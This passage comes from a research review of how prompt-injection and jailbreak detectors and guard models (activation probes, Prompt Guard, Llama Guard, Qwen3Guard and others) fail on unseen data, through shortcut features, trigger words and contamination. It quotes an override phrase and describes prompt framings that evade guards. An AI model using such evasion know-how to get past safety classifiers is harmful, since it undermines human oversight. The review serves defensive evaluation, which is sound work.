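Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.03. A negative value means the feature switched from evidence of an attack to evidence against one, or the reverse. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The Llama figure depends strongly on the cut-off, ranging from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

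Low retention is weak evidence of an artefact. When several features carry similar information, a classifier can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions much. A genuine sign of an attack will also lose weight if the only dataset containing that attack is held out. Mosscap is the only large source of password-extraction attempts, and it accounts for six of the shortcut features, more than any other dataset.

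### Evidence against a simple explanation

If the 14 features caused the fall, removing them should improve scores on held-out datasets. When Fomin removed them, the average AUC on the datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on deepset and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav. Fomin suggests that other features compensate because they carry the same information, and does not claim that the shortcut features caused the fall.

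Datasets with both classes give a second reason to doubt that the probe simply learned to identify the source. Half of jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset does not help predict the label, yet it had the largest gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy. The gap averaged 12.5 points across five datasets with both classes (excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious). The classes could still differ in other ways within each dataset, for instance if its makers took the attacks from one place and the benign prompts from another. The held-out dataset could also contain unfamiliar attacks or follow different labelling rules.

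Fomin also tried seven standard remedies for classifiers that depend on the source of their training data. The last one in the table used Gemma, and the others used Llama-3.1-8B:

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that a second network cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
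| Give prompts from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set the suspected shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The most informative of these experiments removed the 16 directions that identify datasets. Recall rose by 21 points on LLMail and fell by 34 on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. The directions that identify datasets therefore also carry information about attacks. They held only 9.2% of the probe's weight, though this is far more than the 0.4% expected by chance.

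The failure of the seven remedies is less conclusive than it sounds. None of them adds more varied data. Four only reweight or rebalance the existing prompts, and the original probe already balanced the two classes. Fomin also says that the tuning was not exhaustive and that better settings may exist for the first method in the table.

### What the method can exaggerate or hide

The pooled AUC compares scores from 17 different probes, which may use different scales. If one probe gives an attack 0.4 and a benign prompt 0.1, while another gives an attack 0.9 and a benign prompt 0.6, each ranks its own pair correctly, for an AUC of 1. But after pooling, the first probe's attack scores below the second probe's benign prompt, so only three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. This problem barely affects cross-validation, because its five probes train on nearly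 the same mixture of data.

Part of the 8.4-point gap could therefore come from pooling. Pooling can also hide failures because it adds easy comparisons, such as a general-knowledge question against a blatant attack from an unrelated dataset. AUCs calculated within single datasets avoid both problems. For the six datasets with both classes, they ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard, so the probe clearly ranked prompts badly on BIPIA at least.

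The recall figures have a different weakness. Fomin flagged a prompt when its score exceeded 0.5, so low recall could mean either that attacks scored no higher than benign prompts or that all the scores in that dataset were low. Both seem to be partly true of HarmBench. David and Fomin found an AUC of 0.81 for HarmBench on the same model in a follow-up that used a shared benign pool. That is far worse than the cross-validation score but far better than guessing, which the 42.8% recall might not suggest. The AUC rose to 0.91 when they added a short instruction to classify the message and then read the activations.

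No single threshold would have worked well on every dataset. The threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. Lowering the threshold on BIPIA raised F1 by 17 points, but this is not a real improvement, because 95% of the dataset is malicious and flagging every prompt gives an F1 of about 0.98. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

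Both of these problems can make the failure look worse than it is, while similarity between datasets makes it look milder. When Fomin held out AdvBench, the training data still contained HarmBench, and vice versa. With both held out at once, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Holding out whole categories of attack lowered accuracy on jailbreaks and injections by only about one point. In Fomin's audit, 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign, so the FPRs on supposedly new benign datasets may be too low.

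Fomin also chose each model's layer and token position by accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the results slightly overstate the accuracy that a developer who has to choose them before seeing new data could expect.

### The probe against released detectors

Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with two detectors released by Meta: Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for jailbreaks and injections, and Llama Guard 3, a successor to the guard model described earlier. A third competitor was Llama-3.1-8B itself, with an instruction to judge each prompt as safe or unsafe. The fairest comparison sets the probe's threshold to match each competitor's FPR on the five benign datasets. The table gives recall in per cent:

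| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at 0.4% FPR | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% FPR | Llama as judge | Probe at 4.4% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Injections in documents and emails | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Injections in tool output | – | 24.3 | – | 87.9 | 21.5 | 94.5 |
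| Secret extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 63.4 |

The probe did much better than Llama Guard on everything except harmful requests, which Llama Guard is mainly designed to detect. It did worse than Prompt Guard on three of the four kinds of attack that both could process. Fomin writes in the summary that, at equal FPR, the probe leads all three competitors on injections hidden in documents and tool output, but in the table it does not lead all three on documents. Neither Meta detector could process the tool-output prompts in their original format.

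At its default threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 71.2% of jailbreaks and 66.7% of injections in documents and emails, but also 6.8% of benign prompts. These recall figures are not comparable with Prompt Guard's, which were measured at a false positive rate of 0.4%. The false positive rate also matters when comparing two specialised injection detectors. ProtectAI's flagged 8% of injections in documents, emails and tool outputs, and 4.2% of benign prompts. deepset's flagged nearly every attack, but also 82.4% of benign prompts.

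Llama's results as a judge depended on its instructions. In a separate test on injections, recall ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the instructions, and FPR ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. The 7.1% in the table is therefore a result for one set of instructions, not a limit on the method.

The probe also had an advantage that the held-out design does not remove. It was trained on 16 datasets assembled for the same benchmark, some of them closely related to the test data, while the other detectors were ready-made. Zenity's business is protecting agents, so the company also benefits from a finding that existing products miss attacks on agents. Others can check the finding using the released code and public datasets.

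### Other studies with unseen sources

Several other research groups have found large drops when a classifier meets prompts from new sources. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, combined nine sources of jailbreaks and harmful requests. They first split all the prompts at random, then trained on four sources and tested on the other five. The table gives recall:

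| Classifier | Random split | Five sources held out |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word frequencies | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| Random forest on word and character frequencies | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2B, a larger one | 97.1% | 66.5% |

Slightly lowering the usual threshold of 0.5 would not have fixed the word-based classifiers, one of which scored 72% of the new attacks below 0.35. Gemma's F1 on the five sources was 0.80 when they were left out of training and 0.997 when it trained on the random split. But that split drew on all nine sources, so Gemma had probably trained on many of the test prompts.

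The test set is also 97% malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.985. Majhi and colleagues highlight another small model, Mamba, for reaching 0.981. Its accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 40 of the 100 benign prompts. The 100 are probably JailbreakBench's benign prompts, which are unusually hard to classify because they resemble harmful requests. Mamba may also have had an unfair advantage from training on the five sources, because Majhi and colleagues describe a single version trained on their general jailbreak data and do not say that it excluded them.

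Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, used a more balanced test. They trained classifiers on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset, then tested them on equal numbers of harmful prompts from HarmBench and benign instructions from Alpaca. DeBERTa's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.854, and RoBERTa's from 0.982 to 0.868. At an FPR of 5%, DeBERTa's recall fell from 94% to 52%. Training on only 694 prompts may partly explain the weak results, and the starting figures are imprecise because the original test had only 40 benign prompts.

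New prompts were not always harder to classify. Akinrele and Gowda's simplest classifier, based on word frequencies, had an AUC of 0.896 on the original test and 0.923 on a collection of injections mixed with deliberately confusing benign prompts. It also had a higher average F1 on that collection than any of the more complex models.

Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe mostly on plain harmful requests and tested it on 12 families of jailbreak. Its average AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 across language models. With thresholds set on real users' prompts, its average recall was 40% to 71% at a target FPR of 5%, and 19% to 42% at 1%. On both Llama models, the probe missed nearly all the jailbreaks that add an adversarial string. On Llama 3, the AUC for these jailbreaks was 0.586, so the probe barely ranked them above benign prompts. On Llama 2, it was 0.882, so the main problem was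 the threshold, as it was for MTK.

Training on a single malicious dataset can be even worse. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), accuracy dropped by 15 to 99 points on new data. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), by contrast, calls transfer from one broad safety dataset relatively good. Its probes kept high recall on other datasets but had low precision, which the paper attributes mainly to different definitions of harm.

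### When unseen attacks cause no drop

Two studies found almost no loss in performance. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) grouped jailbreaks by strategy, such as role-play or an appeal to ethics. They held out each of five strategies in turn and trained BERT, a small language model, on the rest. On the unseen strategies, its AUC was between 0.99 and 1.00 and its recall was between 92% and 100%, compared with a recall of 98.3% in an ordinary random split. Recall was lowest for ethical appeals, the strategy least like the others.

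*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) concerns attacks that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. In each test, its detector was trained on three of four attack families and tested on the fourth. Average recall was 99.98%, with no false alarms among the roughly 1,000 benign prompts in each test.

Both studies tested on new attacks, but not on entirely new sources. Hawkins and colleagues took nearly all their jailbreaks and all their listed benign prompts from one collection. The study of leaked instructions split its benign prompts at random, so the training and test sets shared a source. A classifier could do well in such a test by learning to recognize that benign source and flagging everything else. The test would not measure how many false alarms the classifier would raise on benign prompts from other sources.

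There are also reasons specific to each study. Hawkins and colleagues took most of their strategy labels from a classifier that was sometimes wrong, and one prompt could use several strategies, so the training data may have included examples of a supposedly unseen strategy. Attacks that try to extract hidden instructions all have the same goal, which a detector might legitimately recognise in any attack family. These results are compatible with Fomin's if classifiers perform better on a new strategy in familiar-looking data than on data from an entirely new source.

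### Shortcuts that every dataset shares

Holding out a source does not expose an artefact that the remaining sources also contain. One intrusion detector, for example, transferred successfully between two datasets from the same laboratory by relying on TTL values. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found another shared artefact in tests of AI agents that read emails, web pages and files.

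Kale and Vishwanath used AgentDojo, which simulates four applications: banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. In the usual test, a probe must distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. For comparison, they built a classifier that used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without access to the words or the agent's activations. It still had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.96 across six language models when trained on two applications and tested on the other two.

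AgentDojo places injections at predictable moments in every application it simulates, and the injections usually make the text longer. Probes trained in the usual way reached 0.97 to 1.00 in the same kind of test. Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack in the unseen applications with the same moment in a conversation without the injection. The probes' median AUC was 0.90, so they had learned something about injections, but at the default threshold they also flagged a median of 70% of the harmless moments.

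## Wording that classifiers mistake for harm

Testing a classifier on held-out datasets can show that it fails on new prompts, but not what it learned in training. *False Sense of Security* investigates what probes learn by editing the test prompts. The researchers turned harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same sentence structure, then changed the structure too. They conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and alarming words instead of harmfulness. Later studies partly confirm this, but also find probes that detect more than the words.

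The probes were support vector machines that read the activations in a chat model's last layer at the final token of the prompt. The researchers tested seven chat models and took at most 500 prompts from each dataset.

### Harmful requests that passed as benign

For the within-dataset tests, the researchers mixed one malicious dataset with one benign dataset and kept 20% of the prompts for testing. Accuracy was consistently above 98%. For the cross-dataset tests, they trained on benign prompts from Alpaca and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of results across the seven models:

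| Malicious training data | Accuracy within the datasets | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Benign Dolly prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

The probes passed most unfamiliar prompts, whether harmful or not. Trained on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe for Gemma-3-27B missed every HarmBench prompt.

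One possible explanation is grammatical. Alpaca consists largely of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe could separate the two by form alone, and it would then fail to flag HarmBench's harmful requests because most of them are commands. This explanation fits the low recall, but the researchers did not test it. It is also too simple, because the same probes flagged only 5% to 11% of Dolly's prompts, many of which are questions. The probes may have relied on a narrower pattern, such as a question about a sensitive subject.

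Each test set contained only one class, and the paper reports results at a single threshold, without an AUC. A lower threshold would have caught more harmful prompts. But a badly placed threshold cannot fully explain the results, because the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data.

### Word counts, swapped words and paraphrases

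The first of three follow-up studies replaced the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which count only words or short sequences of words. Within the datasets, their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so the probes' near-perfect scores there prove little. But two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways, so the result does not show that the probes also relied on vocabulary.

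In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifiers that used only word counts had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks on public datasets. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined a word-count detector applied to a chatbot's replies. The detector had learned to associate successful jailbreaks with phrases such as "here are" and "you should", which are common in any set of instructions.

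For the second study, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts as benign. In the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove their original phrasing. The table shows the share that the probes correctly passed as benign:

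| Model | Source of prompts | Harmful content replaced | Then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The second study is good evidence that a prompt could trigger these probes without harmful content, but the size of the effect is less certain. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the edited prompts were probably nonsense. Many were probably also near-copies of malicious prompts in the probe's training data. For MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 prompts, the results include 11% and 17%, which would be impossible if only the 20 held-out prompts had been edited.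 A probe that classified prompts by their similarity to training examples would do badly on such a test.

The paraphrasing study supports a weaker conclusion than it appears to. These probes tended to pass anything unfamiliar, so the recovery may mean only that the paraphrases no longer resembled the malicious training data. The researchers did not paraphrase the harmful originals in the same way. If they had, and the probes had still flagged the harmful paraphrases, the recovery would suggest that the probes could detect harm without the familiar phrasing.

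### Harm that the model can recognise when asked

Changing the probe or the model did not solve the problem. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval had a recall of 23% to 46% on AdvBench, whether they used activations from the first, middle or last layer. A small neural network failed on the edited prompts about as badly as the support vector machine, and results were similar for models with and without chat training.

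However, when asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of the chat models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. This suggests that the models can recognise harm but that training a probe on two narrow datasets does not isolate the relevant information. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers did not report the models' answers on the edited prompts, whose wording does not match their harmfulness.

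David and Fomin combined the two approaches by adding the short instruction described earlier, which asks the model to classify each message as malicious or benign. They also trained their probes on 12 datasets instead of two. At an FPR of 1%, recall on HarmBench rose from 17–31% without the instruction to 45–62% with it, depending on the model. On AdvBench, it rose from 21–78% to 77–94%.

David and Fomin also tried an instruction with the meaningless labels A and B, which improved the AUC about as much on average. They present this as an answer to the finding about trigger words. It does show that words like "malicious" in the instruction did not cause the better ranking. But the prompts themselves still contained alarming words, and the benign prompts were mostly ordinary conversation. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

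### Alarming words in harmless questions

XSTest is a dataset of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones that use similar words. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its harmful counterpart asks how to kill a person. The original paper, *XSTest* (2023), tested chatbots and attributed their refusals of harmless requests to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. The probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts.

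*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a very different result. Schwarz trained probes for five models on 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, and set the thresholds to catch about 95% of further AdvBench prompts. These probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The false-alarm rate on XSTest therefore depends heavily on the training data, the type of probe and the threshold.

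A classifier can also have a low false-positive rate without understanding the prompts. Schwarz's word-count classifiers, trained on the same 200 prompts, flagged only 1% to 5% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Word counts can't establish that killing a process is harmless, so the low rate is more likely due to the difference in style between XSTest's short questions and AdvBench's commands.

Schwarz then built a harder test from 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for help causing harm and the other for help with legitimate work. The probes' AUC fell from at least 0.996 on AdvBench and XSTest to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. At the original thresholds, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

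The probes detected some of the difference, scoring the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But a harmless request on one topic could score higher than a harmful request on another. Even when Schwarz reset the threshold using other pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same activations raised far fewer false alarms (0% to 21%) but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

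The word-count classifiers did much worse on the pairs, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, close to guessing. This is evidence that probes do more than count words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* supports the same conclusion with probes trained on XSTest itself. Each test held out one type of harmless prompt and its harmful counterparts, so the alarming words appeared in both classes. The probes had an average AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

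That advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a separate dataset of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes' AUC was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about what is harmful. Still, the gap between the two groups of harmless prompts suggests that these probes respond partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds.

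### Training with matched harmless prompts

If both classes contain the same topics and phrasing, a classifier is less able to use them as shortcuts. When Schwarz trained classifiers for three models on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest, the AUC rose to between 0.98 and 0.995. The classifiers also reached 0.93 to 0.98 on two further collections of pairs. But word-count classifiers trained and tested in the same way on the 70 pairs reached 0.95, so the harmful and harmless requests still differed in wording despite the matching. Language models drafted the pairs and Schwarz selected them by hand, and either step could have left consistent differences between the two classes.

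Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tried to control for vocabulary at a much larger scale. They observe that probes reach near-perfect scores on some public safety datasets after only 32 labelled examples, often because the words alone reveal the label. To prevent this, they built six datasets of up to a million examples each, in which harmful and harmless requests are paired and differ by only a few words. For example, one harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and its harmless partner asks the same about stage money. When a word kept appearing only in harmful requests or only in harmless ones, they used it in the other kind in later pairs.

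For jailbreaks, they put both requests from a pair into the same one of 261 disguises, such as a role-play. A probe cannot separate these prompts by recognising the disguise. With a million training examples, the probes' error followed the same form on all six datasets:

E = A × N^(−α)

E is 1 minus the AUC, N is the size of the language model, and A and α are constants fitted to each dataset. On a dataset of true and false statements, the error fell from 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. A word-count classifier would gain nothing from a larger language model, so the drop suggests that the probes use more than vocabulary. But the test examples came from the same process as the training examples, so the results do not measure how the probes would do on prompts written by other people.

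Kale and Vishwanath applied matching to the agent data described earlier, where probes had learned where injections usually appear in a conversation. For each attack with a particular format, they added the same moment from a conversation without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added the attacker's request as plain text, labelled as an attack. The table compares the same type of classifier with and without these additions. Each figure is the median percentage flagged across six models at the default threshold:

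| Test case | Known applications, standard data | Known applications, matched data | New applications, standard data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 59 | 17 | 39 | 6 |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 95 | 11 | 81 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 81 | 33 | 58 | 15 |
| Attack in plain text | 97 | 96 | 89 | 58 |

In known applications, the matched data removed most false alarms and barely reduced recall. In new applications, the classifier missed many more plain-text attacks, partly because all its scores were lower there.

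Each addition mostly fixed the shortcut it was designed for. Adding only the moments without injections still left 89% of the formatted notices flagged in known applications. The repair also helped only partly with other formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats that had no harmless examples in training, the classifier flagged 49% of them, down from 92% before the repair. A developer would therefore need to know about each shortcut and add harmless examples for it.

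### Trigger words in injection filters

Words such as "ignore" and "disregard" cause similar false alarms in filters for prompt injection. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in injections than in benign prompts, then had GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless prompts containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked the results. The final set has 339 prompts, 113 for each number of trigger words.

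The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that several detectors passed and the percentage of attacks they caught:

| Detector | NotInject passed | Other benign prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| deepset | 5.3 | 34.1 | 91.5 |
| ProtectAI (second version) | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| InjecGuard | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

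ProtectAI's detector shows the effect of trigger words most clearly, because it handled other benign prompts fairly well. Prompt Guard and deepset's detector flagged most benign prompts of any kind, so trigger words explain only part of their failure. Llama Guard 3 did best on NotInject, but it is designed to detect harmful content and missed most of the injections. Because NotInject has only one class, Li and Liu's description of 50% as random guessing means little.

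To find the trigger words of their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu ran a first version on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens, and retrained the detector with them. The share of NotInject prompts passed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. The NotInject result may be too favourable, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training prompts and the test prompts in much the same way. But the share of other benign prompts passed also rose, from 81.4% to 85.7%.

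Newer detectors still have this problem. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged a third of harmless prompts about security. They examined the weights of a simpler word-count classifier that also raised many false alarms. Apart from very common words, the words that most raised its estimate that a prompt was an attack included "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden". It gave an attack probability of 0.72 to a request to explain why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase, and 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks. Shire and Kim could not inspect their neural detectors in the same way, so they showed only that the word-count model relies on these words.

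In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) rewrote an XSTest prompt about a fictional character's credit card and found that moving the phrase "credit card details" could reverse a harmful-content guard model's decision. They trained an alternative that estimates how probable the whole prompt would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then chooses the label that fits better. They report that it wrongly flags fewer harmless prompts with unsafe-looking cues than other guard models do. It also uses a different underlying language model and different training data, so the new method may not be the only reason for the improvement.

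Trigger words are a less arbitrary clue than the time-to-live values in intrusion datasets, because many injections tell a model to "disregard" its instructions. A detector that ignored such words would lose evidence. The harmless prompts most likely to contain them come from people who write about attacks or defend against them, and a test set with only general benign prompts will include few such prompts.

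## Released guard models on new prompts

Researchers who train a classifier themselves know what is in the training data, so they can leave out a dataset to test on. They often don't know what a company used to train a guard model it has released. Alibaba trained one version of Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million samples, according to *TWGuard* (2026), but readers can't tell from that total which public datasets are included. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Prompt Guard 2's training data only as "a large corpus of known vulnerabilities".

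A guard may therefore have trained on the prompts in a public benchmark. This form of leakage is known as benchmark contamination. The obvious remedy is to write new prompts, but a guard can also do worse on these because they are harder or because they call for a different judgement from the one it was built to make.

### A guard trained on its own benchmark

Developers can check for contamination directly. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) compared six Polish benchmarks with the training data of its own guard model, ignoring case and spacing. Of the 900 prompts in one benchmark, PL-Guard, 899 were in the training data. The guard's F1 on PL-Guard was 0.997. On four other benchmarks, with any matching rows removed, it was between 0.56 and 0.67.

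Górski and colleagues attribute the PL-Guard score to memorisation and exclude it from their results. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the size of the gap does not measure the effect of memorisation. For example, one benchmark counts profane social media posts as negative if moderators left them up, and the guard flagged 86% of those posts. To measure the effect, the researchers would have to retrain the guard without the PL-Guard prompts.

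Measured overlap with the training data does not always explain a high score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports that its guard caught all but four of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, and that at least 27.1% of this test set overlaps with the training data. Even if all four misses were outside the overlap, recall on the other 3,220 or so prompts would be 99.9%. On English versions of the same prompts, recall was only 88%. The Russian score may be high because the guard trained on many similar Russian attacks, or on near-copies that the overlap check missed.

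### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

The best-known evidence that released guards fail on new prompts comes from Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Most of the new prompts presented a request as part of academic research or ordinary business, and others used emotional pressure or told the model to ignore its rules.

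Young's published comparison covers nine of the ten guards, and all nine were less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that training on public benchmarks may have inflated the scores, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot prove this.

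Benign prompts make up about 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one (10 of 145). A guard that never flagged anything would therefore have an accuracy of about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 31 points with no change in its behaviour.

Recall avoids this problem, and Young's figures are detailed enough to estimate it. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the new prompts correctly. At most ten of these were benign, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. The same calculation for all nine guards gives:

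| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
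| Llama-Guard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(These estimates assume 500 benign public prompts. The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445, and the results fit the smaller total if 100 benign prompts from JailbreakBench are left out.)

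Llama-Guard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so the different mix of harmful and benign prompts explains nearly all of its 26-point gap in accuracy. The mix does not explain the results of the three strongest guards, whose recall fell by at least 30 points.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's gap was small, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and misclassified a third of the benign ones. A classifier that guessed at random would have no gap, so a small gap is not evidence that the model works well. Some of its errors may be due to output format, because in 11% of cases it replied to the prompt instead of classifying it. Young nevertheless suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely.

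The new prompts were also designed to be harder. Young contrasts the openly harmful requests in public benchmarks with new ones that could plausibly come from a researcher or an employee. The guards did worst on the prompts with a business setting, misclassifying 97% of them on average.

Some of the new prompts are barely harmful. The published examples include a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix, and a bereaved customer's request for a late refund. Young counts both types as prompts a guard should block. A guard that passes them may be applying its developer's policy correctly, especially if that policy does not cover a shop's refund rules. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but the guards may have been built to apply a different standard.

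Guards with high recall on well-known attacks missed most of these prompts. Contamination could be part of the reason, but Young changed the wording, difficulty and type of request all at once.

### A perfect score and a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop in *GuardNet* for Protect AI's prompt-injection detector, which Li and Liu also included in their comparison. The detector's F1 was 1.000 on a test set of 50 prompts and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. Neves and colleagues call this evidence of memorisation.

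That is unlikely to be the main explanation. The detector, released in 2024, got its perfect score on a private test set that a language model wrote for the GuardNet project, so it almost certainly never trained on those prompts. But the detector may have trained on public attacks that the language model imitated, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the set as partly leaked.

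JailbreakBench also tests a different task, because its harmful prompts are plain requests, not injections. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for prompt injections in English and states that it does not detect jailbreaks. The detector flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones, which is roughly what one would expect given its purpose.

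Llama-3.1-8B, a general chat model, caught 91% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8% of the benign ones, so the harmful requests were not especially hard to recognise. Neves and colleagues list the detector's F1 of zero as its best at any threshold, but flagging all 200 prompts would give 0.667, so the zero must come from a fixed threshold. The detector's AUC was 0.600, slightly better than guessing.

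Neves and colleagues also say that JailbreakBench's attacks appeared after the detector's release. But the attacks and the detector both date from 2024, and 45% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests come from other collections.

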